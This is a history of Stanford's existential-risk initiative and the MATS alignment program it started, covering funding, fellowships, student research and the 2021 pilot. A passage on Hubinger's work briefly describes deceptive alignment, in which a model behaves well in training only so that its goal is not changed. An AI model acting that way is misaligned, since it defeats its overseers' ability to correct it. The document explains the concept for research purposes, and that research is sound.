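# The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the MATS alignment scholars program it started

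## How the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative began, 2019–2020

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a program in which Stanford faculty and students study threats to humanity's survival and try to bring more students into that work. It opened in May 2020 and is part of the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a Stanford research center. It is still active, and the agenda of its *SERI Symposium 2026* ranges from weapons of mass destruction to AI and geopolitics.

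MATS trains researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. SERI started the program in late 2021 as ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, and people called it SERI MATS until 2023. It soon worked from Berkeley, dropped the Stanford name and became an independent nonprofit. SERI stayed at Stanford, and AI was only one of its subjects.

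An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilization would not recover. SERI also uses the term "global catastrophic risk" to mean much the same thing. Other writers also apply that term to smaller disasters, such as a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people but did not end civilization. SERI's founders had the larger kind in mind. One of them, the epidemiologist Stephen Luby, described the worst cases short of extinction in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) as the loss of all scientific understanding and all art, with "no hope of recovery". SERI opened during the first spring of the COVID-19 pandemic, which did not meet that standard.

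### A course on human extinction

SERI grew out of a course on preventing human extinction. Luby, a professor of medicine at Stanford, had earlier worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He grew up in Omaha, the site of an air command base that he considered especially exposed to Soviet missiles, and according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020), this set him thinking about extinction early. In the summer of 2017 he emailed Paul Edwards, a historian of science and technology, to ask whether he wanted to teach such a course. Edwards had just taken a job at Stanford and was still in Ann Arbor. He had never met Luby and knew nothing about him, but he agreed within half an hour.

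According to a Washington Post story, which the Anchorage Daily News ran as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), Edwards joined the project in 2018. The earlier date is probably right for the email, because it fits Edwards's memory of where he was living and his CISAC biography, *Paul N. Edwards*, which puts his return to Stanford in 2017. The two men presumably spent 2018 building the course.

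Edwards had taught in Stanford's Program in Science, Technology and Society from 1992, and for two years in the computer science department, before he left for the University of Michigan in 1999. His book *The Closed World* (1996) is about how computers, military strategy and the cognitive sciences shaped one another during the Cold War, and *A Vast Machine* (2010) covers the computer models behind climate science. When he returned to Stanford, he became a senior research scholar at CISAC and director of the science, technology and society program, and kept his Michigan professorship. The founders of the initiative, which later started an AI alignment program, were an epidemiologist and a historian of nuclear war and climate science, and neither did research in machine learning.

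The course, "Preventing Human Extinction", first ran in spring 2019 as THINK 65. Luby later said the interest in it surprised them. In its second year, when the pandemic moved it to Zoom, it had about 100 students. The two still teach it, now as COLLEGE 107, according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* page.

According to the syllabus for its second run, *Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020), the course covered ways that extinction or near-extinction could happen within the next hundred years. Students attended two lectures and two discussion sections a week and wrote one long paper in stages over the term: an annotated bibliography, an essay on a pathway to disaster and the obstacles to preventing it, an outline, and a final version. Only eight of the nineteen lectures dealt with particular threats. The other eleven covered topics such as why people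 discount remote dangers, how badly experts forecast, how to act on problems that have no clean solution, and, in a lecture by Luby, whether it matters if humans go extinct sooner rather than later. One of the two required texts was Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a book about errors of judgment.

### The four risks and the place of AI

Eight lectures covered four threats, with two on each: pandemics, nuclear war, environmental destruction including climate change, and artificial intelligence. Luby lectured on natural and engineered pandemics, and Edwards on nuclear war and the environment, all subjects close to their own work. Luby also gave the AI lectures, although AI was not close to either man's work. SERI adopted the same list of threats.

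Luby's first AI lecture covered the risks from the narrow systems of the day and the prospects for more general ones. Students read journalism on autonomous weapons and an article about China's ambitions in AI. The second lecture was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and how little chance there might be to learn from experience with it. The reading was parts of *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the course's two required texts. In a 2019 talk, summarized in Stanford University's *What's likely to cause human extinction*, Luby said that an AI could threaten humanity just by being competent, without turning evil. For example, if someone told a machine that was indifferent to human survival to make as many paperclips as possible, it might turn every living thing on Earth into paperclips.

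Edwards, by contrast, had expected students to worry about AI in surveillance, misinformation and weapons, which he considered extremely serious, but he found that some cared more about an AI that would become as smart as people and destroy them. He was still unpersuaded of that danger in 2023, when he told the Post's reporter that an AI takeover of the necessary computers was "not happening", because too many humans were in the loop and would be for 20 or 30 years. He ranked climate change as the bigger threat. By then he did think there should be room to study AI safety, and Luby had rearranged his AI lectures to emphasize the nearer dangers. SERI's two directors therefore never shared one view of the risk for which the initiative later became known outside Stanford, and SERI's design did not require them to agree.

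It is harder to say how much students cared about AI in 2020. Edwards's recollection dates from a few months after ChatGPT's release, when AI was widely discussed, and hindsight may have sharpened it. The applications for SERI's first summer program are better evidence because they were written at the time. According to The Stanford Daily, SERI received scores of detailed proposals on issues such as nuclear policy, bioengineering and climate change, which was the most common topic. The proposals gave little indication that the initiative's largest offshoot would train AI researchers.

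### The student group

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to choose the careers and donations that do the most good. Members of its Stanford club, Stanford EA, did most of SERI's work, but the club could not have done so in early 2019. For a few years it had held only poorly attended weekly discussions and an occasional talk, with effectively one organizer. That organizer started looking for successors in 2019, and Kuhan Jeyapragasan, a student of mathematics and computer science, was among those who responded.

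Jeyapragasan had come to Stanford to become a doctor but began to doubt that medicine was the best way to help people. Searching online for something like "most impactful careers", Jeyapragasan found the website of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice from an effective altruist point of view. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Jeyapragasan recalled going to a few meetings of the Stanford club, feeling out of place among people who had read far more, and staying on the margins for about three years. A 2019 retreat for group organizers changed this, though Jeyapragasan got to go only because another member could not.

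At the retreat, Jeyapragasan learned that its host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, would pay people to organize local groups. The centre's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) describes grants that typically ranged from $5,000 to $100,000 and emphasized groups that wanted to move from volunteers to full-time paid organizers. Jeyapragasan applied, gladly gave up a planned teaching assistantship, and from September 2019 had a grant for 20 hours of organizing a week. Jeyapragasan estimated actually working about 40 hours a week while also studying for a master's degree, and thought perhaps half of that time would have been enough for the essentials. The rest went to reading, long conversations and getting other students excited enough to organize too.

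Some early efforts failed. The club's first introductory program put 15 to 20 students in one large weekly discussion with catered food. Only one of them became more involved afterwards, mostly because of a friendship with an organizer. Jeyapragasan then switched to groups of two to five students per organizer. After that, one to three new people each academic quarter became committed enough to help run the club. The organizers usually ate lunch together, some lived together, and they came to treat the club as a group of friends with a job to do.

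Jeyapragasan described these events in a 2021 account that calls Stanford EA one of the largest such groups in the world. The account deserves some caution because Jeyapragasan wrote it to convince students elsewhere that they could do the same. Jeyapragasan also acknowledged in it that most of the growth came in the second year, 2020–21, while the first year produced five to ten dedicated organizers and SERI itself. The description of the first year is consistent with reporting from the time. The Stanford Daily reported in June 2020 that SERI had around 20 undergraduates, some of them alumni of the course and some members of Stanford EA.

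Having money for a paid organizer also helped. Jeyapragasan, writing under the name kuhanj, warned other clubs that this was "a privilege most groups don't share". Being in the Bay Area, near sympathetic professionals, helped as well, as did luck in finding capable co-organizers.

The club's goals also help explain what SERI became. Jeyapragasan measured success mainly by how many members planned their careers around doing the most good, and had learned that students responded much better to talk of careers than of donations. Regular programs kept people involved in a way that one-off talks did not. A summer of paid research with a mentor suits that strategy well, and the first thing the students designed was a summer program.

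### Open Philanthropy's grant and the launch

The remaining partner was Open Philanthropy, the main funder of both SERI and MATS. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommends grants, and most of them are paid for by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It had already supported CISAC. Its *Course Development Grants* page lists "Preventing Human Extinction" among courses that it had not funded but would have been excited to fund.

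After the course had run once, by Luby's account, "someone at Effective Altruism, maybe Kuhan" contacted the two teachers, and Open Philanthropy contacted Luby. Those conversations led to a plan to help students who took existential risks seriously. The Stanford Daily's article at first implied that Jeyapragasan, a student, had introduced the professors to the funder. Two days after publication, the paper corrected the article to say that Jeyapragasan had not connected Luby and Edwards to Open Philanthropy's money and had designed SERI with others.

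The two sides of the partnership may still have shared a funder. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* records a September 2019 grant of $1,755,921 that went partly to community-building grants, the program that was paying Jeyapragasan. It is unclear whether any of that money reached Stanford, since the Centre had approved Jeyapragasan's grant around April.

In December 2019, about five months before the initiative had a public name, Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for student education about global catastrophic risks. Its grant notice, *Stanford University*, names the university as the recipient and does not mention SERI. Luby and Edwards planned to use the money to expand their existing work with student research and a speaker series.

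SERI launched on Friday, 15 May 2020. It planned to run the speaker series and offer $7,500 stipends, funded by Open Philanthropy, for 10 to 20 undergraduate summer projects. Accepting every proposal would have cost millions of dollars. SERI also hoped to tie its activities to a new concentration called "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions" in the science, technology and society major. The concentration grew out of the course but was broader, because students could work on a large Bay Area earthquake or genocide as well as threats to the whole species.

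Luby and Edwards brought a popular course, academic standing and the ability to set up an activity within the university. CISAC gave the initiative an institutional home and a reputation among people who make security policy. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, later noted in *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* that CISAC's last co-director, Colin Kahl, had become an under secretary of defense, and that Condoleezza Rice had begun her career with a CISAC fellowship. Stanford Global Health was also a partner. Open Philanthropy provided the funding, and the students did most of the work. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that people who had been in the EA community for only about a year were soon running one of the few programs anywhere on existential risk. In 2021 he said that the club's members had started and run most of SERI's programming, while acknowledging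 that SERI could not have existed without the faculty directors and Open Philanthropy.

In the 2019 talk, Luby argued for doing this work at a university. He said that governments look only a short way ahead, nongovernmental organizations have little money, and corporations have no incentive to protect humanity, while a university has experts in many fields and a steady supply of young people with fresh ideas. The argument is reasonable, but it overlooks the problem of students graduating. Jeyapragasan finished the master's degree in 2020, and knew from Stanford EA's past that student groups can nearly collapse when their organizers leave.

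### Larger grants after the first year

Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant of $1.5 million over two years, six times the size of the first. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* dates it to January 2021. The Open Philanthropy notice again describes the purpose as student education, but it lists more uses, including student fellowships, research, career development, speakers and, for the first time, faculty support. The 2023 newspaper story says that more than $1.5 million went to "launch" SERI, but that figure combines the two grants. SERI launched with $250,000, and the larger grant came after its first summer of work.

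By June 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had also given SERI $125,000, and Effective Altruism Funds had given it $60,000, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* entry. If those figures are complete, Open Philanthropy provided about 90% of SERI's grant money.

EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) grant list describes the $60,000 as general-purpose support through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that handles money and logistics for university research groups and is independent of UC Berkeley despite its name. University accounts can be slow and restrictive, and an outside charity can often spend money faster. MATS would later depend on a related and more complete arrangement called fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives and spends money for a project that is not a separate legal entity.

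### The case Founders Pledge made, and its doubts

Founders Pledge, which recommended SERI to its donors some time after April 2021, wrote the fullest outside assessment of the young initiative. It saw SERI as a way to build an academic field and supply it with people, rather than to reduce any particular risk directly. Few organizations worked on existential risk, and SERI was so new that an early donor might have an unusually large influence on what it became. Stanford and CISAC gave it credibility and the ability to bring important people together. As evidence, the recommendation cited SERI's first conference, held that April, whose speakers included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the New START arms treaty.

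A success at Stanford might also lead other leading universities to set up something similar, since their administrators watch what their peers do. By 2021 there was some early support for this, as Jeyapragasan was crediting SERI with inspiring an initiative at Cambridge and another about to start at Harvard and MIT, although the influence seems to have passed between student organizers rather than administrators. A prestigious Stanford fellowship might also let some doctoral students interested in existential risk start working on it sooner. They often put it off until later in their careers because, as the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves had observed, disciplines tend to regard very applied work as intellectually undemanding.

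In its recommendation, Founders Pledge acknowledged that SERI had no long track record, which made it a riskier bet than an established institute, and that its effects would be spread thin and slow to appear. An undergraduate who became interested through SERI might not be in a position to achieve anything for many years, and SERI would be only one of several influences on them. Founders Pledge called it only "plausible" that SERI could help persuade students to give all or part of their careers to these problems, and that some of them might become top scholars and policymakers. That seems about right for the evidence it had. A strong list of conference speakers shows that Stanford can attract them, but it is weak evidence of what the students in the audience will be doing ten years later.

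Founders Pledge's assessment was only partly independent of Open Philanthropy, which was already SERI's main funder. Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's background research and gave its support as one reason for trusting SERI. It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made several unrelated grants to Founders Pledge. The assessment could still be right, but donors who took it as independent confirmation of Open Philanthropy's judgment would have been counting much of the same evidence twice.

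The list of what SERI would do with more money had two items. The first was to hire a postdoctoral fellow, at about $100,000 a year, who would research existential risks and teach one or two undergraduate courses. The second was to pay part of the salary of Edwards, SERI's co-director, for which Founders Pledge asked its donors for $100,000 a year. Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford, and grants and gifts supported his work there. He was by this time an emeritus professor at Michigan, so the Stanford position was presumably his main one.

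## The summer research fellowships of 2020 and 2021

SERI ran its first summer program remotely from 22 June to 28 August 2020. Students worked full time on research projects, each with a mentor who knew the field. SERI planned to fund 10 to 20 projects, and only Stanford students could apply. In 2021 the program had about 70 participants and took applications from anywhere in the world. SERI called it an internship that year, although its website and its funder also used the word "fellowship".

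### From proposal to project

In May 2020, The Stanford Daily reported that applicants had to find a mentor and write a project proposal. Less than two weeks later, it described a slightly different process, in which applicants proposed risks to investigate and SERI matched them with mentors. Both may have happened, since an undergraduate who wanted to study nuclear policy might not know anyone to ask. Students who did not receive a stipend could still do a part-time project or attend the speaker series, where SERI expected some of the mentors to talk.

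SERI's guide for later applicants shows what the initiative was selecting for. A proposal had to be under 500 words and contain a research question, a method for answering it, an argument that the project would help reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts. The argument about risk was probably the hardest part. Applicants had to think about who would use the findings, what decisions those people would make differently, and how the research would reach them, so relevance to nuclear war or AI was not enough. SERI accepted that any one project might lower the risk only very slightly.

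The guide includes pairs of good and bad examples. SERI considered the worst outcomes that climate models imply for solar geoengineering to be within its scope, but not the effects of climate change on health in California. It thought a student could build simple models of how a crisis between states escalates in ten weeks, but could not work out in that time which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics. SERI also advised applicants against shallow overviews of problems that experts already studied. These rules would have excluded many ordinary proposals on climate change, the most popular topic in 2020.

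SERI did not expect applicants to already know the field. It suggested starting with a Wikipedia article and its references, and it held office hours for people who wanted help narrowing an idea. The first recommended reading was an article by 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers nonprofit, and the suggested sources on AI included OpenAI, DeepMind and the AI Alignment Forum, a website for informal research. Students with no connection to effective altruism could apply, but they would come across much of its literature while preparing to do so.

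During the summer, the students had advice from their mentors and a program of talks and discussions. Founders Pledge lists several reading groups that SERI ran in this period: one on the safety of transformative AI, one on biosecurity with Cambridge University, one on existential risk and the social sciences, and one on *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. The 2026 fellowship still combines ten weeks of mentored research with talks, discussion groups and social events, according to CISAC.

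Amy Dunphy, a student who worked on the initiative, told the Daily that SERI wanted to be a community of people who approached the problem from different angles "and are friends with each other". Stanford EA had already found that friendship kept people involved in the club. The summer program gave students ten weeks to make friends, although in both years they had to meet over video calls.

### How the program grew to 70 people

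The pandemic forced SERI to run its first summer fellowship online. An online program needed no housing or office space at Stanford, and it could admit a student in another country about as easily as one on campus. Mentors could also live anywhere. Jeyapragasan later said that the organizers saw the move online as a chance to open nearly all of their programs to people elsewhere.

In 2021, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford that studied existential risk, could not run its own summer fellowship for junior researchers. FHI researchers and staff offered to help with SERI's program instead, and FHI advertised it on its website. Founders Pledge says that SERI hosted the 2021 program with FHI researchers.

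FHI's absence would have made little difference if the program had taken only Stanford students. Without FHI's help, SERI would have had to find more of the online program's mentors itself. Jeyapragasan estimated that SERI was running a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk and the long-term future that summer, and attributed this partly to FHI's absence. There must have been few such internships if SERI's 70 places made up most of them.

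The program needed more money to pay stipends to so many people. In May 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for them. The grant went to the nonprofit BERI rather than to Stanford, which was probably easier because many of the participants had no connection to the university. Time was also short, since applications had closed on 21 April and the summer was about to begin.

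The $210,000 would have paid for 28 stipends at the 2020 rate of $7,500, or for 70 stipends of $3,000. So either the stipends were smaller than in 2020, some participants did not get one, or SERI paid for part of the program from another source. The most likely other source is the $1.5 million grant from January 2021, which Open Philanthropy meant partly for student fellowships. Claire Zabel was Open Philanthropy's grant investigator for both grants.

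Oliver Zhang, a student on the board of Stanford EA, ran much of the 70-person internship within a year of first getting involved in the club, according to Jeyapragasan, who noted that several other organizers also took part. Zhang founded MATS a few months later. By then Zhang had recruited mentors, selected applicants and kept a remote research program running, or had at least worked closely with the people who did.

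### The April 2021 conference

SERI held a free online conference on 17 and 18 April 2021, just before summer applications closed. Jeyapragasan reported more than 1,000 attendees from over 50 countries. *Apply to the Stanford Existential Risks Conference* lists Stuart Russell, Rose Gottemoeller, Toby Ord and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano among the speakers. The application took about five minutes, and SERI offered to mail accepted applicants a free copy of *The Precipice*.

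SERI wanted the conference to bring together academics and professionals from the small field of existential risk. It offered one-to-one meetings in which students could find mentors, researchers could find funders, and employers could find staff. SERI also extended the summer internship deadline to the Wednesday after the conference, so attendees who became interested over the weekend had three days to apply.

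Jeyapragasan said that student organizers "and myself" had run almost all of both the conference and the internship. Jeyapragasan had already graduated, so this was not entirely the work of students, and FHI's researchers also helped with the internship. It is still impressive that such an inexperienced group could organize a conference of that size and a 70-person research program in the same few months. Attendance is a weaker measure of commitment because the event was free and online, and the figure comes from one of the organizers.

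### What the students worked on

Founders Pledge mentions two projects from the first summer. One was a study of the nuclear hotline, a direct communication link between rival governments for use in a crisis. The other tried to forecast the speed of an "AI takeoff", which usually means AI's progress from roughly human abilities to far greater ones.

For the second summer there is a longer list. SERI's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* features nine projects, on these subjects:

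- **AI:** how to infer the goals of several people from their behavior; China's approach to making AI policy; and, judging by its title, a machine learning project on giving advice and improving it from users' feedback.
- **Technology races in general:** treaties that states would have their own reasons to keep.
- **Biology:** a model of a global outbreak of a bird flu that could spread between people; and the safety and security of engineered communities of microbes.
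- **Nuclear war:** nationalism, media and public opinion in India.
- **Food:** balanced diets for a world in which something, such as smoke from a nuclear war, has suddenly blocked much of the sunlight.
- **Environment:** how to manage ecosystems that people have changed into something new.

Two of the nine projects are clearly about AI. The advice project is probably a third, and the one on technology races is a fourth if one counts work that applies to AI along with other technologies. AI had the same share as biology if only the first two count, and was the largest subject but still a minority if all four do. These were only nine projects from a program of about 70 people, and SERI may have chosen them to show its range, so the full program could have had a different balance. The list does show that AI had not displaced other subjects in SERI's summer program by the time MATS began.

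### Learning goals from people who make mistakes

One of the AI projects became a paper, *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches someone's behavior and tries to infer the reward function behind it. This interests alignment researchers because people find it very hard to write down everything they want. The paper examines how inverse reinforcement learning can work when the system watches several imperfectly rational people at once. Sage Bergerson listed SERI as an affiliation and gave a New York University email address, so Bergerson probably could not have applied a year earlier.

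Bergerson systematically reviewed the existing methods and compared how they dealt with two problems. The first is human error, which can be random or consistent. In Bergerson's example, four people play soccer on a small grid. On a rainy day they all miss passes, which is random error. A player biased toward nearby options errs consistently by shooting when a pass to a distant teammate would be better. A system that assumed perfect play might conclude that the player likes to shoot.

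Most of the methods that Bergerson found deal with this by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose well. They make the probability of a whole course of action τ proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is its total reward, so an option worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. This works reasonably well for noise but less well for particular biases. The calculation also has to cover every possible course of events, so it is practical only for small problems.

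The second problem is that each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Early methods assumed a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Reaching one may take far more knowledge and computing power than people have, and a game can have several equilibria. Bergerson looked at looser alternatives, including the correlated equilibrium, in which people's choices can be linked, for example by a shared signal.

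Bergerson's example is an intersection where two drivers meet. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 4. If both go, they crash and each gets 0. If only one goes, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. Suppose a traffic light picks one driver at random to go and tells the other to stop. Neither can gain by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and each gets 3 on average. Without the light, the drivers could each decide by tossing a coin. This is a Nash equilibrium, but they sometimes crash, and the average is 2.5. Correlated equilibria are also easier for a computer to find than Nash equilibria.

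Bergerson concluded that the Nash equilibrium describes human behavior poorly and that more general concepts work better, though the evidence in the review is less clear-cut. When one group of researchers tested methods based on the Nash and correlated equilibria on the same two grid games, both recovered the true rewards almost perfectly. The researchers noted that the games may have been too free of noise to expose a difference. In another test, on a competitive game, the rewards inferred by a method that allows for imperfect responses had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for an earlier imitation method.

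Bergerson thought the best approach might combine a looser equilibrium with recursive reasoning, in which the system models people who are themselves thinking about what others think, but left testing this idea to future work. That seems a sensible scope for a ten-week project. A student could read and compare the field's methods in that time, but building and properly testing a new one would have been much harder.

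### Safety in a technology race

SERI also supported another paper in the same line of research as the featured project on treaties. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) thank SERI and Open Philanthropy for funding and logistical help. Their paper is about information rather than treaties, and they do not call it a summer project.

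They asked whether a race to build a dangerous technology becomes safer when the competitors know how far along their rivals are. In their model, two states compete to build something like a powerful AI system or a new biological weapon. Each state has some research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The winner's technology works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

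A successful winner gets 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If the rival wins and succeeds, the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity between the two. With η = 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster. State 1's chance of winning is

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is low, luck matters a lot and the weaker state often wins, but when m is very high, a state even slightly ahead almost always wins.

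When m is large, a state can gain by cutting safety. Suppose two bitter enemies (η = 1) have equal capability and both choose safety of 0.9. Each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.45. If one state cuts its safety to 0.8 and m is 1, its chance of winning rises only to about 52% and its expected payoff falls to 0.42. If m is 50, the same cut raises its chance of winning to over 99% and its expected payoff to about 0.79. But its rival has the same incentive. If both cut their safety to 0.8, each again has a 50% chance of winning, and a disaster is more likely.

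The three researchers compared races in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or both their own and their rivals'. States that discover a large gap between them compete less, which improves safety, but those that discover they are nearly level may cut safety drastically to win. In most cases the first effect is larger, so public information makes the race less risky than private information does. When the race is highly decisive, the second effect is larger and public information makes the race riskier.

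Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, because it is then fairly clear how effort turns into success, and low when researchers have to search widely for something that works. Another danger arises if the loser can also cause a disaster, because each state then has some reason to leave safety to the other. The race gets riskier as the loser's safety matters more.

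These results concern incentives in a simple model with two states and one choice of safety level. They give a reason to doubt that more transparency always helps. To use them in a real race, however, a government would need some idea of how decisive the race was, which the model cannot provide. The paper's main historical example shows how little states may know. The United States developed the atomic bomb without knowing how far Germany had got, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

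### What the fellows did next

Little public information exists about the careers of the 2020 and 2021 fellows. Neither SERI nor its funder appears to have published a systematic follow-up, and the papers give only small hints. Bergerson's review is dated 6 September 2021, so at least one fellow had turned a project into a finished paper by around the end of the summer. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept revising their work on technology races until August 2023, but it is unclear whether any of them had been a fellow.

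The best-documented career from the summer program is therefore that of an organizer, Zhang. Jeyapragasan also counted about ten people who had gone from knowing little about EA to being very committed to careers guided by it. But that count covered all of Stanford EA's activities, and Jeyapragasan had led the club.

Even with better records, it would be hard to tell how much the program changed careers. Applicants were already interested enough in existential risk to write a research proposal, so some would have worked on it anyway. The detailed applications SERI received in 2020 far outnumbered the places it could fund, so it could have compared the later careers of students who narrowly got in with those of students who narrowly missed out. With so few places the comparison would have been rough, but more informative than a list of successful former fellows.

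### Programs modeled on SERI

Of the initiatives that Jeyapragasan credited to SERI's example, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) existed by mid-2021, and organizers planned to start the one at Harvard and MIT later that year. Jeyapragasan thought that opening SERI's programs to people outside Stanford had played an important part in creating one new initiative with a summer research program.

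CERI is a network of academics and students at the University of Cambridge. For summer 2022 it offered a paid, ten-week research fellowship similar to SERI's, with mentors, open to undergraduates and other aspiring researchers. The main difference was that fellows would work together in an office in Cambridge. CERI expected around ten of them to work on AI safety, either alignment or governance.

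SERI and CERI also had the same main funder. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given nearly $750,000 for the Cambridge fellowship, according to the EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* entry, more than three times its 2021 grant for SERI's summer stipends. The shared funder makes it harder to say how much of the spread was due to SERI's example, because students at Cambridge could see both that the format worked and that someone was willing to pay for it.

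## The MATS pilot under one mentor, 2021–2022

Around late October 2021, Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop started a trial of MATS, a program for people who wanted to do research on AI alignment. MATS offered one field, one mentor and that mentor's list of problems, whereas SERI's summer fellows could propose a question about almost any large threat to humanity.

### The gap after the reading course

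By 2021, effective altruists in Cambridge, England, had run the first round of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course for newcomers to AI safety that later grew into the organization BlueDot Impact. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) People who finished the course knew some of the main arguments but had no obvious way to start doing research. Zhang and Warlop wanted to help them move from reading about the problems to working on them, part time or full time.

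Ryan Kidd, who took part in the pilot and now co-leads MATS, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest way for a researcher to win a funder's confidence is to publish an excellent paper and get a reference from a top researcher. Someone fresh from a reading course usually has neither, which is one reason this step is hard. A program with a mentor could help with both, because scholars would publish something and a known researcher would see their work.

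The pilot had only one experienced theorist, but in the long run the organizers hoped for a self-sustaining community in which experienced theorists would take on new ones and steer them toward particular problems and, with luck, research organizations.

### Why the program began with theory

The "Theory" in the program's name meant reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments, though the organizers admitted that they had no precise definition of alignment theory. One of their examples was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper that their mentor, Evan Hubinger, had co-written.

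Machine learning is a form of optimization, since it repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its score on a task. Hubinger and the other researchers asked what would happen if the resulting model were also an optimizer, meaning that it searched for ways to achieve a goal of its own. Hubinger explained on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that they called this "mesa-optimization" as the opposite of meta-optimization, since the extra optimizer is one level below the expected one, not above it. The model's goal might differ from the one its designers intended. In the case that worries alignment researchers most, called deceptive alignment, the model behaves well during training only so that training will not change its goal.

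Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and had earlier interned at OpenAI under Paul Christiano. According to the MATS profile *Evan Hubinger*, Hubinger later moved to the AI company Anthropic to lead its Alignment Stress-Testing team, and has done both very theoretical and very empirical research.

When the organizers announced the program, they did not explain why they had chosen theory, but they offered to discuss it. Two likely reasons are that Hubinger was then best known for theoretical work, and that theory needs no computing cluster or engineering support, so people could do it from home in their spare time. But theory is harder to judge than experiments, which can fail visibly, because the quality of an argument about AI systems that do not exist yet is largely a matter of opinion. At least one reader of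 the announcement wanted to copy the program for research on present-day systems instead.

### Selection and the six-week trial

The organizers found candidates by asking mentors of the Cambridge course to name promising participants, whom they then interviewed. This was quick, and a mentor who had watched someone discuss the material for weeks probably knew more about them than an application form could show. But it left people who had studied alignment on their own, or had taken a different course, with little chance of hearing about the pilot.

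Those who passed the interview joined a paid trial of 10 hours a week for six weeks. They worked through a reading list that Hubinger had put together. Each then chose one piece of existing research from his selection, usually a post on the AI Alignment Forum, and wrote a new post explaining and extending it.

Hubinger read each post and decided who would go on to two months of original research on a problem from another of Hubinger's lists. Scholars could work alone or in teams. The organizers hoped to support them for longer if Hubinger thought their research was good. Open Philanthropy paid for the pilot with three grants totaling $195,000.

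Asking for a piece of work is a sensible way to choose researchers, and the work was useful even when the writer did not continue. It is less certain that a good explainer will also have good new ideas, which is presumably why the organizers asked for an expansion as well as a summary. A bigger weakness was that everything depended on Hubinger, who chose the reading, the source texts and the research problems, and judged the results. A candidate whose good ideas about alignment did not appeal to him had nowhere else to go within the program. The organizers knew they needed more mentors, so they invited other researchers Hubinger knew to take on a scholar whose post they liked, and planned to add mentors in later rounds.

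### The December posts

The organizers planned to publish 10 to 15 posts between 7 and 17 December 2021, on the Alignment Forum and on LessWrong, a related discussion site. They asked readers to vote and comment, so that Hubinger's would not be the only opinion. LessWrong's *MATS Program* list includes five posts from those days:

| Author | Subject | Reading time | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
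| Cameron Berg | What theoretical neuroscience offers alignment | 23 min | 66 | 18 |
| Ryan Kidd | Knowledge that people cannot get out of a model | 8 min | 27 | 6 |
| L Rudolf L | AI systems that change the data they later face | 16 min | 33 | 4 |
| Callum McDougall | Whether different minds form the same concepts | 19 min | 44 | 9 |
| Oliver Sourbut | Motivations, natural selection and training curricula | 42 min | 16 | 0 |

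The list covers only posts that someone has tagged, so it probably leaves out several others from the trial. The points come from readers' votes, including any cast since 2021, and measure popularity at least as much as quality. Sourbut's post, by far the longest, received no comments, perhaps because few people finished it.

Some of the feedback was very good. McDougall had written about the researcher John Wentworth's hypothesis that a wide range of minds and machines will summarize the world using the same natural concepts. Wentworth commented that McDougall had attached a 70% estimate to the claim that human values are natural concepts, when Wentworth had given it for the claim that the things people care about are. Wentworth also noted that McDougall spent most of the section on evidence answering objections and gave few positive reasons to believe the hypothesis. McDougall replied with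 several. Newcomers normally struggle to get such a careful reading from the person whose idea they are explaining.

### One post in detail

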